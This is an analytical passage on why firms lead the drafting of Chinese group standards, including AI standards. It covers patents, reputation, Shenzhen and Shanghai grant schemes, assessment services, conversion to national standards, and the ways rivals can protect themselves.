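Suppose a company's AI agent records every action it takes, while rival agents keep only a summary. If the company leads the drafting of an agent safety standard and the first draft requires full records, its product may comply on the day the standard is published, while its rivals still have months of engineering to do. The company may be acting in good faith, since its engineers may think full records are good practice, and users might agree.

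A patent increases the advantage because rivals may then also need a licence, although associations are supposed to ensure that patents are disclosed and licensed on fair terms. A patented method can also help a standard win a public grant. Applicants for Shenzhen's group-standard grants must show that their standard is innovative, and the city market regulator's 2026 application guide lists the use of patents as one kind of evidence. This doesn't show that any firm led a standard in order to spread its patents.

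The value of a favourable text depends on who has to follow it. *Strategic technology competition revisited*, by Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, describes the 2003 dispute over WAPI, a Chinese security protocol for wireless networks. China planned to require it in every device sold in the country. The United States and others called this a trade barrier, and China compromised. Wi-Fi became the standard there too, though WAPI stayed mandatory in places such as government departments. WAPI's backers had the text they wanted but lost the guaranteed market, which a T/CAS standard starts without.

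### Reputation and tenders

Chinese officials and industry often repeat the saying that "first-tier firms set standards", second-tier firms develop technology and third-tier firms sell products. Zhu and colleagues cite the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency, among their sources for it. If customers believe the saying, being named in a standard's foreword is good advertising for a company, whatever the standard contains.

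Officials also treat drafting standards as part of running a business well. The 2023 Measures on enterprise standardisation list helping to write standards, including group standards, among the basic tasks of a company's standards work. A firm that leads the drafting of a group standard can cite that work when dealing with regulators.

The advantage in tenders is harder to establish. In August 2026, a mobile-communications federation released three AI standards, one of which grades AI service providers. Its promoters say it will help customers choose between suppliers. If a buyer asked for a particular grade, a supplier that had helped write the grades would already know what evidence to prepare. But the promoters' claim doesn't show that any customer has used the standard this way, and a company that helped draft it may still get a poor grade.

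### Money from cities

Shenzhen recruits leaders for group standards through open calls (揭榜挂帅), in which organisations come forward to take on a listed task. Shenzhen's standards plan includes AI among the fields where the city has used this method.

The 2026 list, *2026年团体标准创新实践“揭榜挂帅”项目榜单*, has 68 projects. Companies lead 19 of them, and bodies such as associations, hospitals and universities lead most of the others. The Shenzhen Data Exchange leads three, including guides to compliance in trading generative-AI services and to the quality of training data. Both subjects matter to the exchange because it needs buyers to trust what they find there. A local university leads a standard on watermarks for AI-generated content. The Association isn't due to publish any of the 68. The list mentions no funding or conditions, so companies gain recognition from being on it, not money.

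Shenzhen's operating rules limit its grants to completed work. Two of the city's districts, Nanshan and Longgang, add their own money. Shanghai's market regulator sets out a different approach in its guide for applicants, *2026年度上海市标准化推进专项资金项目申请指南*.

| Scheme | Who can claim for a group standard | Main conditions | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Organisations operating in the city | At least three adopters, a year of effective use, and experts' judgement that the standard is excellent | Scaled to the year's budget |
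| Nanshan district | Leaders and participants | A city grant from 2024 | 16% of the city grant for leaders, 6% for participants, up to 500,000 yuan a year each |
| Longgang district | Leaders | A city grant and a valid certificate from a relevant certification scheme | 80,000 yuan for one standard, 160,000 for two, which is the maximum |
| Shanghai, 2026 | The issuing association only | A city department has adopted the standard | No sum in the guide |

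Nanshan district rewards leading the drafting more than participating in it. With a city grant of 100,000 yuan, a leader would get another 16,000 from the district and a participant another 6,000. The district's policy allows up to 50% and 20% of the city grant, but a tight budget had cut both rates by about two thirds.

These sums could matter to a small company, and Shenzhen gives small firms priority, but the sums are unlikely to explain why a company the size of Ant Group joins a drafting group. The money is also slow and uncertain. A group standard in Shenzhen's 2026 round must have taken effect in 2024, and a company starting a draft can't know whether three organisations will adopt the standard or how much the budget will cover. In Shanghai, drafting companies can't claim the city grant for group standards, so it is a poor explanation for the AI agent projects there.

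It is unclear whether a T/CAS standard would qualify in Shenzhen. The guide isn't limited to local associations, but the city must manage the standards work or include it in its statistics.

The order of names can also affect who gets paid. For national and sector standards, Shenzhen generally pays only the first five organisations listed in the foreword, and Shanghai treats the first as the leader. The order may be a poor guide to who did the work, but a company that expects its group standard to become a national one has a reason to care about its position from the start.

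### Selling assessments against the standard

The Beijing New Scenario Technology Assessment Centre (北京新场景科技评估中心) helped draft two of the federation's three AI standards. The first grades how well a company uses AI on five levels, based on its technology, operations, governance and how far AI has become part of the business. The second covers AI service providers, from consulting and installation to testing, support and security. The press release that 中华网 carried on publication day also announced that the centre had launched assessments against both standards.

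This is the most direct link between drafting and business in any of these cases. A company can read the standard without paying the centre, but it may want an outsider to confirm its level, and the centre can present itself as an assessor that took part from the beginning. The centre describes the service as third-party assessment, which is fair in that it is separate from the company it assesses, although it isn't independent of the standard.

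The release is publicity and gives no prices, customers or revenue figures. It doesn't show that the centre joined to sell assessments, and the centre didn't lead work on either standard. It also doesn't mention any exclusive right, so other firms may be able to offer the same service.

The government also wanted such standards. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated the government's 2024 plan for AI standards as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). The plan calls for standards that assess the maturity of AI services and for "standards service companies" to become more prominent. Policy may therefore have influenced the two standards as much as an assessor's business plan did.

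Government-run committees create similar work. The industry ministry's AI committee, MIIT/TC01, had nearly finished a sector standard for testing embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, by the end of 2025. CAICT, a ministry research institute, had already based a round of tests on it. Six companies completed the tests, according to SESEC, which doesn't mention whether the companies paid.

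### Becoming a national standard

Since August 2023 the state has had special rules for turning a group standard into a recommended national standard, which SESEC translated as the *Interim Provisions on Conversion of Association Standards into Recommended National Standards*. A converted standard is still voluntary, but it carries the state's name instead of an association's.

A candidate must also suit the national system. The Measures on national standards, which took effect in March 2023, reserve national standards for requirements that need to be the same across the country. These include common terms, interfaces that let products work together, test methods, and requirements that lead an industry forward. A test that works on any chatbot might qualify, but one company's preferred way of building a chatbot would be hard to justify as a national standard.

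In January 2026 the Standardization Administration ordered 76 such conversions and gave each six months. It asked national technical committees to involve the associations and the main drafting units, and to speed up public comment and technical review. Much of the time saved presumably comes from starting with a finished text. The process benefits the original lead drafter, which keeps a place in the project, while newcomers have only a few months to argue for changes.

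Fifteen of the 76 standards concern SparkLink (星闪), a short-range wireless system that an industry alliance standardised under the code T/XS. Huawei is a drafting unit for all fifteen and is listed first in seven. CAICT is listed first in three, China Mobile and a Shenzhen technology company in two each, and ZTE in one. The standard for the system's architecture has 36 drafting units, including Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Lenovo, which compete with Huawei in phones or computers. Huawei has a central role, but its rivals had a chance to object, and they also gain if their devices can connect to one another.

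A firm whose text becomes a national standard also faces one fewer source of competing standards, because the 2023 Measures on sector standards bar ministries from issuing a sector standard where a recommended national one already exists. In exchange, the firm accepts more exposure over patents. Under the rules on patents in national standards, the state publishes the full draft, with the known patents, for 30 days.

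No T/CAS standard is on the January list. Thirteen entries begin with T/CASAS, but that is the code of a Beijing semiconductor alliance. Projects close to AI include three parts of a "digital retina" standard for video systems and a standard for grading the quality of 3D digital humans, all from other associations. A firm that wants a national AI standard can't cite a T/CAS precedent from this list, though one batch doesn't show that the state never adopts the Association's work.

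A project can get onto the list with a single drafting unit. Two of the 76 projects did, one on testing composite materials and the other on measuring niobium in steel.

### The Association or a ministry committee?

A firm could instead take its proposal to MIIT/TC01, which attracted more than 800 member organisations and set up eight working groups in its first year. The firm could also approach SAC/SC42, the national AI subcommittee under the market regulator, which had developed more than 80 national and sector standards by mid-2025. SESEC thinks the two bodies may compete.

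The usual argument for using an association is that it's faster, because it can publish standards on its own authority. TC01, by contrast, had 52 standards waiting for the ministry's approval at the end of 2025. But the difference isn't always large. The federation's AI standards took more than a year, and the Association's hypertension guideline took about two years just to reach public comment. A fair comparison would need start and finish dates for similar projects at both kinds of body.

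Control probably matters more. A company can propose a T/CAS standard using a draft it has already written, and it may be able to choose many of its partners. In TC01 it has to persuade a working group whose other members have their own products, and then a ministry with its own priorities. This is an inference from how the two systems work, and a company with good ministry contacts might find TC01 easier.

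The ministry route is sometimes unavailable because the sector-standard Measures exclude requirements that cut across industries, as well as those for general products and services. This rule could exclude a standard for AI agents used in hospitals, banks and factories, whereas an association isn't limited to one industry. A national standard would also be possible, and a group standard could be a first step towards it.

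The ministry committee has more prestige. The ministry's chief engineer addressed its meeting in December 2025, and the embodied-AI standard has also become a project at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The Association has a long history and a national name, but people inside it have criticized the quality of group standards in general. Shi Wei 师伟 and colleagues (2023) wrote in *团体标准的标准化对象分析* that poorly chosen subjects, low quality and irregular management were still problems. Three of the five authors worked at the Association.

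Group and sector standards differ less in legal weight than in prestige, because sector standards are normally voluntary too. Rules that bind everyone come from other sources, such as mandatory national standards. In 2026, the Standardization Administration ordered work on one for the security of AI agents (国家标准委, 2026). A company that wants to influence what every agent must do needs to take part in that project.

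### Whether rivals can protect themselves

When the lead firm writes the first draft and gains from it in several ways, it may write rules for its own benefit. Group standards are voluntary, so a competitor can ignore one it dislikes as long as customers don't care about it. This protection weakens when buyers put the standard in their contracts. A grant that depends on adoption also gives the lead firm a reason to recruit adopters. Shenzhen requires three adopters, and its guide doesn't exclude the drafters from the count.

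Rivals can also publish their own standard through another association. This might work well for grading AI services, because customers could compare the two sets of grades and prefer the stricter. It works less well for a wireless system, where devices must share one method to connect. Writing a second standard also costs money, which burdens a small firm more than the leader it wants to challenge.

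Competition law is a stronger protection on paper. The Standardization Law bans using standards to shut out competitors, and rules that the market regulator issued in 2023 forbid companies to use patents and other intellectual property to form monopoly agreements or abuse a dominant position. The 2023 rules could cover an agreement among drafters to refuse rivals a licence, but probably not a requirement that happens to suit the lead drafter's product, particularly if that company is small and the requirement has a sound technical reason.

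The remaining check is supervision by the market regulator, which voids many group standards and in April 2024 consulted on guidance for closer supervision of how bodies make and apply them. But the "sheep cashmere" case involved a faulty definition and procedure, so it doesn't show what would happen if a drafter tilted a technically sound AI standard towards its own product, which would be much harder to spot.

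To learn whether leading a standard makes firms more successful, a study could follow similar firms before and after some of them led one, and separate the effect of the standard from that of any grant. Simply comparing drafters with other firms would mislead, because large and successful companies are more likely to lead. Zhu and colleagues cite related work on whole economies by Blind and Münch (2024), in which national standards appeared to make economies more local and slow innovation, while international standardisation was associated with more research spending and patenting. The finding on national standards applies to a T/CAS text only if the state adopts it, and economy-wide results can't show whether the firm that led the drafting benefited.
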